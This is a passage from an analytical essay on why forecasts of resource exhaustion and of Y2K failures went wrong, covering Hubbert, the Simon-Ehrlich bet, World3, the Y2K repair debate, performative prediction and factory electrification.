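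Hubbert's own paper showed that oil output could recover after a peak. Output in Illinois peaked soon after 1905, dwindled for a quarter of a century, and then climbed to a much higher peak in 1940, after geologists began to search with seismographs. He expected a third cycle there. He gave Ohio as an example of a single rise and decline, but in 2019 Ohio beat its record from the 1890s. Deming concludes that because a curve may have several peaks, Hubbert's method never had any predictive value. That seems too harsh, since US output was still rising in 1956 and the method predicted a real peak about fourteen years ahead. The method worked for the fields and techniques Hubbert knew about, but it could not predict whether new techniques would start another cycle.

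### Who predicted a shortage?

In 1956, Hubbert himself expected the consequences of a peak in oil production to be mild. He wrote that a peak did not necessarily mean the country would soon run short of liquid fuel, because industry could make it from more abundant fossil fuels such as coal and oil shale. He did expect a widening gap between American demand for oil and American production, and he thought nuclear power would eventually meet energy needs. He was much gloomier later in life, and in 1983 he spoke of a crisis in the evolution of human society.

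Between 1970 and 1973 American oil imports roughly doubled, to 6.2 million barrels a day, which left the country exposed when Arab producers cut off exports in October 1973. Prices quadrupled and drivers queued for petrol. To this extent the peak in American output that Hubbert forecast did real harm. But the immediate cause of the shortage was the embargo, which many people mistook for depletion. President Jimmy Carter told Americans in 1977 that oil and gas were "simply running out" and that world oil output could rise for perhaps another six or eight years. Output rose from 21.7 billion barrels that year to 34 billion in 2018.

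Another group of geologists forecast that world oil production would peak in the early 2000s, and they and their allies made some extreme claims about it. L.F. Ivanhoe wrote of "economic implosion". The engineer Richard Duncan thought that falling oil output would return humanity to something like the Stone Age. Kenneth Deffeyes predicted that the peak would come on Thanksgiving 2005.

Blair Fix argues in *US Oil-and-Gas Production* (Economics from the Top Down) that output of conventional oil did peak in 2005, but that oil from other sources, such as shale, more than made up the difference. On this reading, forecasters were roughly right about when conventional oil would peak but wrong to assume that nothing could replace it. Fix also expects a second American peak, because companies have been drilling fewer wells and can't keep raising the yield of each well. He is surely right that a finite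 supply can't support growing output indefinitely, and he sensibly doesn't predict a date for the peak.

### How a rising price works against a shortage

When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond without anyone having to plan it or know why the price went up. Companies search for new deposits and reopen old ones, and some of the resource becomes profitable to extract and so counts as reserve. Buyers switch to other materials, and people waste less and recycle more.

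There are many ways to avoid a shortage of copper. According to Flanagan, aluminium can replace it in power cables and car radiators, optical fibre in telephone networks, and plastic in water pipes, and scrap already supplies about 30 percent of the copper used in the United States. After the oil price shocks of the 1970s, drivers bought smaller cars, power companies largely stopped burning oil, and producers developed fields in places such as the North Sea. World oil use fell for several years after 1979. American oil output declined for decades despite high prices, so imports and thrift prevented a lasting shortage for most of that time.

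The oil market today shows two limits on this process. The first is that war can cause a shortage, as it can cause a famine, even when the long-term trend does not. War in the Middle East and the partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz have pushed the benchmark Brent price from an average of $69 a barrel in 2025 to a forecast average of $96 in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The second is that supply responds slowly. By August, the main American price had risen from $65 a barrel to an average of $84 for the year, well above the $63 to $69 that companies in the biggest Texan basins say they need to cover their costs. The agency's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports that these companies are drilling more as a result. Yet the agency expects national output to grow by only about 1.5 percent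 this year and a further 3 percent next year, and some of that growth comes from offshore projects begun long before the price rose.

A new mine often takes more than a decade to open. If demand jumps in the meantime, prices can stay high for years, and poorer buyers suffer most. When fuel becomes expensive, a well-paid commuter buys a smaller car, but a family that cooks on kerosene may have to cook less. Both appear in market data as lower demand. Some people go without while the country has enough, as in the famines that Amartya Sen studied.

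Prices also don't protect a resource that people can take for free. Cod from the waters off Newfoundland sold well, but crews paid nothing for the fish they took, and any fish one crew left behind was likely to be caught by another. As cod became scarcer, each catch became more valuable, and nobody had a reason to stop. The stock collapsed, Canada closed the fishery in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The atmosphere has a similarly unpriced and limited capacity to absorb carbon dioxide without harm. For most of the industrial age nobody paid to use that capacity, so there was no rising price to signal that it was running out. The reassuring record of metals and oil is therefore weak evidence about resources like these.

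### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity would keep raw materials from becoming scarcer, and in 1980 he challenged Paul Ehrlich to bet on it. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered a notional $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. If the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. The terms favored Ehrlich, because he could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

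World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, and all five metals became cheaper. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon had some luck. Hannah Ritchie shows in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) that nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier. The price of tin crashed in 1985 because an international agreement to prop it up ran out of money, so the crash is not evidence of how much tin the earth contains.

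*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) applied the bet to every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of them. Ritchie scored each metal separately, over calendar decades, and got a roughly even split. Both counts are less informative than they sound because the whole century contains only about ten decades that don't overlap. In the first count, the period from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with the period from 1951 to 1961. That count also stops in 2008, near the top of a commodity boom.

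Ehrlich could win the bet in most decades even if resources were not getting scarcer. If a price rises by 10 percent in each of three decades and falls by 25 percent in the next, he wins three bets out of four, but the price ends up about where it began (1.1³ × 0.75 ≈ 1).

Ritchie finds that, after inflation, the five metals cost about as much in recent years as in 1900, with chromium a possible exception. Over the same period, yearly copper output grew 40-fold and nickel output 250-fold. She reads this as closer to Simon's view than to Ehrlich's, and that seems right, since Simon originally claimed that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Wages have also risen several times over since 1900, so an hour's work now buys far more metal.

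Simon's win in 1990 should probably have changed people's minds only a little. Suppose he would win 60 percent of ten-year bets if he was right about scarcity, and 40 percent if Ehrlich was right. Someone who began undecided should then have become 60 percent confident that Simon was right. The bet became famous because it was a good story with a clear winner, but a century of prices is much better evidence.

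In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, this time on fifteen trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on measures of human welfare such as life expectancy, and said their offer was like betting on the condition of a running track rather than on how fast the athletes would run. His objection had merit, because most of their items were trends rather than effects on people. But several of the fifteen also involved goods without a market price, and his theory gave him much less reason for confidence about those.

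### The Limits to Growth

The most ambitious forecast of resource decline was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. They wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a private group of businesspeople, scientists and officials.

Critics often accuse the four of predicting that the world would run out of particular metals by particular years. The charge comes from a table of reserves. If reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, then they last only

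t = ln(1 + rs) / r

years. For copper the authors had s = 36 and r = 4.6 percent, which gives 21 years, and with five times the reserves it gives 48. Neither date, 1993 or 2020, brought an end to copper. Mines produced 396 million tonnes between 2000 and 2022 alone, according to ICSG, which is more than the entire reserve of 308 million tons in the table. But the authors offered these numbers to show how quickly exponential growth uses up even a large stock, and said that actual availability would depend on much else.

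The actual forecasts in *The Limits to Growth* came from a computer model called World3. It simulates population, industrial capital, food production, non-renewable resources and pollution for the whole world from 1900 to 2100. At each step it calculates births, deaths, investment, harvests and emissions from the current state of the simulated world, then uses them to update that state. For example, the death rate depends on food and medical care, which both depend on industrial output.

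Resources matter in World3 mainly through the share of industrial capital needed to extract them. That share is 5 percent while more than 60 percent of the original stock remains, 10 percent when half is left, and 50 percent when 30 percent is left. As the share rises, less output remains for replacing worn-out machines, so industry shrinks, and farming and health care decline with it. The model links using up resources to collapse by assuming that extraction's share of capital rises as the stock shrinks. World3 contains no prices, and better technology enters only where the modellers add it.

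The authors ran the model under different assumptions:

- In the *standard run*, which changes no policies, depletion brings industry down early in the twenty-first century and population falls some decades later.
- With twice the resources, growth lasts longer and pollution causes the collapse.
- With technology that improves resource use, pollution control and crop yields together, growth still ends before 2100.
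- In the *stabilised world*, people limit both births and industrial growth from 1975, and there is no collapse.

*The Limits to Growth* concluded in 1972 that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072. The researchers deliberately kept the dates on their graphs vague because they trusted the general shape of the curves more than the timing. Deming's summary that the Club of Rome predicted collapse early in this century fits the standard run but overstates the forecast's certainty.

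Economists objected at once that the model left out the response to prices. Cole, Freeman and colleagues (1973), in *Models of Doom*, showed that steady technical progress of a percent or two a year, if applied widely enough, could put off the model's collapse indefinitely. The *Limits* team replied that such progress takes time, costs money and can't continue forever in a finite world. The two sides disagreed about whether adaptation would keep pace, and they could not use the model to settle this because each side had to supply the answer as an input.

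Several researchers have since compared World3 with what happened. Graham Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, found that data up to 2000 matched the standard run fairly well, and better than the technology and stabilised runs. He reached a similar result in 2014 with data up to about 2010. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used newer data and a revised version of the model. She found the closest match with the runs that assumed double resources or rapid technical progress. In both runs, growth stops within a decade or two of her study, but only the double-resources run ends in a steep collapse. Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data as closely as possible. Their version still overshoots and collapses, with most of the peaks higher and a few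 years later than before.

These comparisons fall well short of confirming that collapse is coming, though headlines have presented them that way. The declines in World3 come mostly in this century, and the runs in which growth continues look much alike until about 2020. Population, industry and pollution did grow roughly as the model projected from 1970 to 2010, but its critics expected growth too, so a good match over those years hardly favours either side. Von Foerster's curve similarly kept matching world population after growth had become too slow to sustain it. The refit by Nebel and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it changed the model's numbers but kept the structure that produces overshoot.

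Turner reads the standard run as showing a steep fall in industrial output per person from about 2015 and a fall in population from about 2030. Industrial output per person has kept growing, apart from a dip during the pandemic. That counts against the standard run, or at least its timing, and helps explain why later data fit the double-resources run better. In that run the world has plenty of raw materials, and the damage comes from pollution, which Turner and Herrington both measure by carbon dioxide. Copper and oil prices may give little warning of that kind of damage.

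## Was the Y2K bug a false alarm or a disaster prevented?

The Y2K computer fault, or millennium bug, had an exact date, unlike the predicted famines and exhaustion of copper. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether repairs prevented a disaster or the fault would have done little damage anyway.

The Y2K bug arose because programmers had long written years with two digits, so that 98 meant 1998. This saved space in the 1960s, when a punched card had only 80 columns, and few programmers expected their programs to be running in 2000. Relias Media's *Software vs. embedded systems* gives the example of a hospital ventilator that calculates how long it has gone without maintenance. In 1999, after a service in 1998, it calculates 99 − 98 = 1. In 2000, after a service in 1999, it calculates 00 − 99 = −99, treats this as about a century without maintenance, and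 shuts down.

Many real systems had the fault. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes what happened when companies set their clocks forward to test their systems. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anybody in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility did it in 1998, the computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. Martyn Thomas ran the international Y2K business of the consultancy Deloitte for several years, so he had a stake in the matter, but the test results are hard to dispute.

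### What people predicted

The claim that computers would mishandle the year 2000 was therefore true. Claims about what this would do to people varied enormously.

- In July 1998 Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a severe global recession at 70 percent, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998). He thought it might be as bad as the slump after the oil shock of the 1970s, as American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug* reported.
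- Australia's foreign ministry warned the cabinet in March 1999 of estimates that up to half of the world's companies and governments would suffer a critical failure, at a total cost of up to $3.2 trillion. The Treasury called this overly pessimistic, The Canberra Times reports.
- Religious writers such as Gary North expected the bug to bring down modern society, as Quiggin recounts in *The Y2K scare* (2005).
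- In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* called local and regional power cuts a distinct possibility, but did not expect a long national blackout or a general collapse.

How to judge a Y2K forecast depends on whether it took repairs into account. Yardeni knew that companies were repairing their systems, but he thought they would not finish in time and predicted a recession. None came in 1999 or 2000, so he was wrong whatever the repairs achieved. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, described what would have happened if the repairs had stopped. He said in an interview in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000) that if everyone had stopped work in early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end", starting with the stock exchange and the banks. The quiet New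 Year does not refute his claim, because the repairs continued.

### What it cost and what went wrong

The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), puts American spending on Y2K at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Estimates of worldwide spending range from $200 billion to $500 billion.

The committee counted hundreds of computer problems in January 2000, most of them quickly fixed and none seriously disruptive. Medicare payments worth $50 million arrived a day late. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down. Dialysis machines stopped in Egypt, and a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people in the far east of Russia without heat. Repairs caused some of the problems. Thomas blames a faulty fix for cutting off the Pentagon's satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

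The list is rough. The committee could not verify every incident or be sure that the date had caused it. It also thought most problems would never become public, because organisations had no reason to report them. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, though reliable news services had found many.

In the worst case that Thomas describes, a computer system in nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further testing. A health visitor in Yorkshire later uncovered the fault after noticing an unusual number of affected babies.

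### The case that repairs prevented a disaster

People who did the work have good evidence that it mattered. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and reported that 35 percent needed fixing, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). The tax authority spent £30 million on the bug, and the government estimated that a failure could have cost up to ten times as much. On those figures, the work was worth paying for if it removed at least a one in ten chance of failure, and the risk in a tax system full of two-digit dates was very probably higher.

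Big institutions could not have waited for something to break before starting repairs. Koskinen points out that federal agencies began coordinated repairs in 1995 and were still working hard on them in mid-1999. A bank with millions of lines of code could hardly have done the same work in the first week of January, with its accounts already wrong.

The clock tests are the closest anyone came to observing what would have happened without repairs. They show how an unrepaired system behaves, but not how quickly the staff would have worked around any failures.

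### Why a quiet New Year proves little

Little happens whether engineers remove a serious danger or the danger was never serious, so it is easy to mistake successful prevention for exaggeration (the preparedness paradox). It is just as easy to credit prevention when the danger was exaggerated, since, as Quiggin observes, anyone who had paid for thorough repairs could always credit them for a quiet New Year.

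To judge whether the Y2K bug was serious, we can look at places that did little to prepare for it. Suppose someone thinks the bug is equally likely to have been serious or exaggerated. In a country that repaired everything, the probability of seeing few failures might be 0.95 either way, so seeing few failures wouldn't change that person's view. In a country that repaired nothing, the probability might still be 0.95 if the bug was exaggerated, but only 0.3 if it was serious. Seeing few failures there would raise the probability that the bug was exaggerated from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.3), or 0.76.

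John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been a public sceptic in 1999, made three comparisons of this kind.

The first was Italy, whose official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* quoted a minister apologising for starting "a little late". In November a British campaign group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and one in Bari erased its 1999 data, but the country carried on as usual.

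Quiggin's second comparison was with small firms. In early 1999 the Senate committee cited a survey in which more than 40 percent of America's 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing about the bug. Few of them reported trouble, and the president's Y2K council explained that firms could fix most problems before anybody noticed. Quiggin took this as an admission that waiting had worked.

The third was the fiscal year. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, began their 2000 fiscal year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would come in 1999, which implies a little under twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

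That argument is the weakest of the three. If one critical failure had been expected in 1999, about two more would have been expected in 2000, and the chance of seeing none in 1999 would still have been better than one in three. Accounting software also handles dates in the new year before it begins, while the equipment that runs factories does not. According to Tech Monitor, Gartner's Andy Kyte had warned that most problems in such equipment would not appear until 2000.

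Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted, and he attributed this to how organisations assign blame. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for the savings and would face a lawsuit if anything broke, a risk that managers could avoid by repairing everything. He favoured vigorous repairs to critical systems and *fix on failure*, or repairing faults as they appeared, for the rest.

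### Was Italy really unprepared?

Defenders of the repairs reply that the supposedly idle countries had done more than it seemed. The Senate committee thought observers had underestimated how much work these countries did in the last two months of 1999, and how hard multinational companies pushed their foreign branches and suppliers. Many organisations simply set their clocks back. Setting them back 28 years, to 1972, keeps the weekdays and the leap day right.

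Latecomers also benefited from the work of those who started early. Repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, reports that automatic tools cut this to a few pennies. Early starters spent about a year testing lifts before learning that they were safe, so others did not have to repeat the tests.

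Italy did spend some money on preparing for Y2K, though it started late. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 that come to $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States, using telephone lines as a proxy for the number of computers. But the American figure leaves out everything spent before 1999, when the United States did much of its work. The full American total of $100 billion comes to nearly $600 per line. By the center's own index, Sweden spent $318 per line and Bulgaria $2, and neither had serious disruption.

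These replies weaken Quiggin's evidence. If an unprepared country got much of the benefit of repairs made elsewhere, calm there becomes more likely even if the bug was serious. If that probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in the earlier calculation, calm raises the probability of exaggeration only to 0.58. But the replies also support his argument about cost. If setting back a machine's clock was good enough in December 1999, replacing that machine in 1998 was probably a waste.

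Quiggin asks why Australia didn't hold back and copy as well. Some countries could have, but somebody had to test the first lift.

Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, compared the repairs to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because their house didn't burn down. The comparison justifies making the repairs at a reasonable price, but it doesn't show that companies paid one. In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) conceded that they had perhaps spent too much.

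Comparing users of the same product is cleaner than comparing whole countries, because some users installed the supplier's fix and others did not. The Senate committee's list includes a few cases. Shops that had skipped a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland could not get into its accounts. In Kazakhstan, the systems that controlled lifts and air conditioning in government buildings failed because nobody had installed the upgrades. Unfixed faults could therefore do damage, though in these cases the damage was a nuisance. The list leaves out everyone who skipped an upgrade and had no trouble, so we can't tell from it how common such failures were.

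### The embedded chips

Fears of power cuts and stranded lifts depended mostly on embedded chips, the small processors inside machines. Koskinen put their number at 30 to 50 billion. The Senate committee reported that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, and the OECD had cited a similar range. That would have meant at least 600 million faulty chips, far too many to find. By the last quarter of 1999, after extensive testing, the expected rate was 0.001 percent, or no more than 500,000 chips worldwide.

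Part of this fall may come from counting different things. Before the rollover, Kyte had already estimated a failure rate of one in 100,000 (0.001 percent) for the simplest chips, which made up more than 80 percent of the total and mostly had no clock. His 2 percent figure was for lasting faults in more complex processors attached to a clock. People who applied it to every chip greatly overestimated the number of failures.

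A chip could cause harm only if it kept the date, used it for something, got it wrong, and then stopped a machine that people could not run by hand. Thomas reports that the food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers. About 10 percent used dates, and 4 percent of those had a problem, so about three controllers, or 0.4 percent of the total, were faulty. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that even a "failure" often meant wrong information on a manager's screen while the service kept running. It complained that people too rarely asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready.

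The risk was in the software that collected readings from the chips. Koskinen explained that the system that set the timing of airport runway lights depended on the year, though the lights themselves did not. Engineers could find and check a control room much more easily than a billion chips.

### Ross Anderson's forecast and survey

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, put numbers on his fears, then went and looked at real systems, and wrote up the result before anyone knew how things would turn out. In July 1998 he gave a university seminar these probabilities for Britain:

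- 5 percent for serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours, a failure of the banks, or unrest after welfare payments stopped
- 15 percent for lesser but still significant disruption, such as the loss of local utilities in some parts of the country
- 60 percent for indirect disruption from business failures abroad, such as a shortage of memory chips or the end of the stock market boom
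- 20 percent for no measurable damage to the economy

He meant the 5 percent only as an order of magnitude, enough to justify a contingency plan. His own plan was a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, which he bought in 1996 partly because he thought chaos was possible.

The university then asked its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges to list and check their systems. These units ran everything from kitchens to particle accelerators, and some treated hospital patients. Most systems were fine, and most of the faulty ones only needed someone to reset the date by hand. The university had to scrap a few, including some laboratory counters, door-entry systems and burglar alarms. Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the bugs found would have seriously disrupted the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January. For example,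 if an electronic door failed, somebody could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour.

He had seen something similar in the 1980s, when companies selling backup computers sponsored papers claiming that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. An IRA bomb in the City of London later wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms, but reportedly none went out of business.

Anderson's survey is good evidence that an organisation can keep working when a computer fails, but it shows less about the worldwide repair effort. He asked what would have happened if the university had done nothing while its suppliers kept fixing their products. Some expensive equipment, such as the university's medical scanners, would have failed without the suppliers' patches. The survey also did not cover any banks or power stations, and in December 1999 Anderson still thought a big company might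 collapse.

He had given a 20 percent chance to the outcome that came closest to what happened. Someone with no knowledge who gave each of the four outcomes 25 percent would have done slightly better, though a single event is a poor test of a forecaster. After the survey, he expected that many things might break but few would matter much, which was roughly correct.

### How much of the money was wasted?

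Thomas and Quiggin are partly arguing about different systems. The evidence supports Thomas on the large programs that banks, payrolls and tax offices relied on. These programs had the fault, failed when people tested them, and took years to repair, so for them Y2K was a self-defeating forecast. Quiggin is right about most small firms and nearly all embedded chips, where the fault was never likely to cause much harm and checking every fax machine and microwave oven achieved very little.

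Nobody knows how the $100 billion divides between the two groups. Some of it paid for new computers that firms would have bought within two or three years anyway, so it was neither prevention nor waste. Governments had ample opportunity to find out but did not try very hard. Australia's effort cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin, writing 25 years after the event in *Y2K*, finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

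Power grids and telephone networks are the hardest case to judge. Their operators were used to keeping service going when equipment failed, which suggests that many faults would have passed unnoticed. But no rich country took an unrepaired grid into the year 2000, so the evidence is about equally consistent with a serious danger that engineers removed and a small one that they overestimated.

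## What breaks the link between a trend and its predicted effect?

Population growth did not lead to mass famine, the use of oil and copper did not lead to lasting shortages, and two-digit years in software did not bring down modern society, but the reasons differed. At least seven mechanisms can make a forecast wrong about a trend's effects even when it is right about the trend, and each has some sign that a forecaster can look for beforehand.

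- *Substitution and price response.* Scarcity raises a price, so buyers switch to something else and sellers look for more, as happened after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Expect this where the scarce thing has an owner and a price, and where substitutes are already on sale.
- *Everyday adaptation.* People adjust for their own convenience, without trying to protect anyone else, as small firms did when they fixed Y2K faults as they appeared. It is likely when the people affected can see the problem early and can afford to deal with it themselves.
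- *Deliberate prevention.* Somebody sets out to stop the harm, as banks did by repairing their software before 2000. The sign is an organisation that has the money, the authority and a reason to act, and preferably one that has already started.
- *A wrong number in the linking assumption.* The reasoning is sound but one quantity in it is badly off, like the failure rate that people applied to embedded chips. Be suspicious of a number that nobody has measured on a sample, or that someone has borrowed from a different kind of case.
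- *A missing complement.* The trend does harm only if something else changes too, much as a failed harvest seldom becomes a famine without war or bad policy. A clue is that the trend has already gone some way with little effect.
- *An opposing trend.* A second trend pushes the other way, as high-yield crops did while population grew. It is often visible when the forecaster is writing, as those crops were to Ehrlich.
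- *Plain delay.* The harm comes after the forecast date, as may yet happen with the pollution in *The Limits to Growth*. Delay is likely when the damage depends on something that builds up slowly, such as carbon dioxide in the air.

Several of these seven causes can operate at once, and with so many to choose from, anyone can explain away a failed warning or dismiss a new one. Forecasters can partly guard against this by checking the signs before anyone knows the outcome.

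### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Forecasts are harder to score when people deliberately prevent the predicted effect, because the forecast itself may have prompted them to act. In his 1936 paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert Merton argued that a public prediction becomes a new part of the situation and so can change what happens next. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Socialist preaching helped workers to organise, and their unions slowed the process Marx had predicted.

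Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case, in which a false belief leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails within two days because no bank can repay everyone at once. Merton mentioned the self-defeating kind of prophecy only in a footnote, calling it the "suicidal prophecy". Neither kind exists in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

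A self-fulfilling prophecy can produce the impact without the trend. The hoarding of rice in Bangladesh in 1974 came close to this.

Merton noticed that someone who starts a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the result as proof that they were right. A forecaster whose warning worked faces the preparedness paradox instead, because the warning looks mistaken once the harm has been prevented. Any forecaster whose prediction failed can use this as an excuse, but others can check whether people with the power to prevent the harm heard the warning, believed it, and then did enough to make the difference. The repairs to bank software meet these conditions, but Ehrlich's famine forecast does not, because plant breeders had started their work decades before his book.

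Whether a forecast tends to defeat or fulfil itself depends a good deal on how people respond to each other. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits. If the radio predicts a jam on the bridge, they go another way and the bridge stays clear. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, because they withdraw their money when they expect others to withdraw theirs.

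### Can a public forecast allow for its own effect?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. The first formal replies were *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954), which studied prices, and Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts the same year. Both showed that a forecaster can, in principle, publish a number that comes true after everyone has reacted to it.

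Suppose that 40 percent of a town would catch flu this winter if nobody made a forecast. The health office publishes one, and each percentage point in it persuades enough people to get vaccinated to reduce the share who fall ill by 0.6 points. If *p* is the forecast and *y* is the outcome, both in percent, then

y = 40 − 0.6p

(with *y* stopping at zero). The office's private estimate of 40 is correct until it publishes it. After that, the town takes fright and only 40 − 24 = 16 percent fall ill. If the office publishes 16 instead, too few people bother with the vaccine and 30.4 percent fall ill. To come true, the forecast must equal the outcome it causes:

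p = 40 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 40 and p = 25

If the published forecast is 25 percent, then 40 − 15 = 25 percent of the town catches flu. Mathematicians call such a number a *fixed point* because the response to the forecast produces the same number.

The 1954 papers proved that a fixed point exists under fairly mild conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a square graph. The forecast is on the horizontal axis and the outcome is on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100, and the two are equal along the diagonal. At a forecast of 0 the outcome can't be below the diagonal, and at a forecast of 100 it can't be above it. A curve showing the outcome for each forecast, drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil, must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere.

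The proof assumes that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, but real responses often jump. Suppose the council closes the schools whenever the forecast is 20 percent or more, which cuts flu to 10 percent. Otherwise it does nothing, and flu stays at 40 percent. Every forecast below 20 is then too low and every forecast of 20 or more is too high, so no single number can come true. Governments often respond to warnings with all-or-nothing measures such as bans or evacuation orders.

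Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can learn from many outcomes and choose partly at random can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. The health office could forecast 19 percent in about a third of winters and 20 percent in the rest. The average forecast and the average outcome would both be just under 20 percent, but every forecast would miss by at least ten points, so the forecasts would not be much use to the town. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very strict tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

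The forecaster also has to know how people will respond, including how far they believe the forecast. If the town trusts the health office half as much, so that each point reduces flu by only 0.3, the correct forecast is about 31 instead of 25. Palacio-Vera thinks this requirement is so demanding that forecasters may never find the correct forecast, even where one exists. In his own model, however, members of groups with plenty of hermits correct their expectations after each mistake and settle into a stable pattern that a forecaster can learn. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

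A correct forecast may not be the best one to publish. If the office forecasts that 25 percent of the town will fall ill, 25 percent do, but if it wrongly forecasts 40 percent, only 16 percent do. An office that cares more about health than about its record has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop believing it.

Grading forecasters on accuracy doesn't remove this temptation. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when forecasts affect outcomes, scoring rules that normally reward an honest probability can give the best score to a forecast that won't come true. This happens in the flu example. The forecast can be read as each resident's chance of falling ill, with a penalty equal to the squared gap between that chance and the result, counting 1 for ill and 0 for well. The average penalty is 0.188 for a forecast of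 25 percent and 0.177 for one of 32 percent. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it leaves fewer people ill, and a rarer illness is easier to predict.

A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by saying what will happen if nobody acts, which in the town example is 40 percent. Koskinen's claim about abandoning the Y2K repairs took this form. If people act, however, others can judge such a forecast only from indirect evidence, such as the clock tests.

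### What factories had to rebuild for electricity

In the best-studied case of a missing complement, the benefit was slow to arrive. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that companies everywhere were buying computers while productivity hardly grew. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once been just as disappointing, with about forty years between the first power stations and the big gains in American factories.

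A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The whole system ran all day even if only one machine was in use, and an engine breakdown could stop the entire plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how electric motors replaced this system in stages.

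1. From the 1880s, some owners took out the steam engine, put in a large motor and kept the shafts. A single motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms.
2. Later, owners divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft (*group drive*).
3. Finally, they put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts altogether (*unit drive*).

The largest gains came with unit drive, because it let owners redesign the factory. Without heavy shafts overhead, a building could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work moved, instead of in rows beneath a shaft, and could alter one department without shutting down the others. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, they also had to change how they recruited, trained and paid workers, who now had more control over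 their machines. Power companies had to build large central stations and connect them across whole regions, which became easier once they were largely free of regulation by individual towns.

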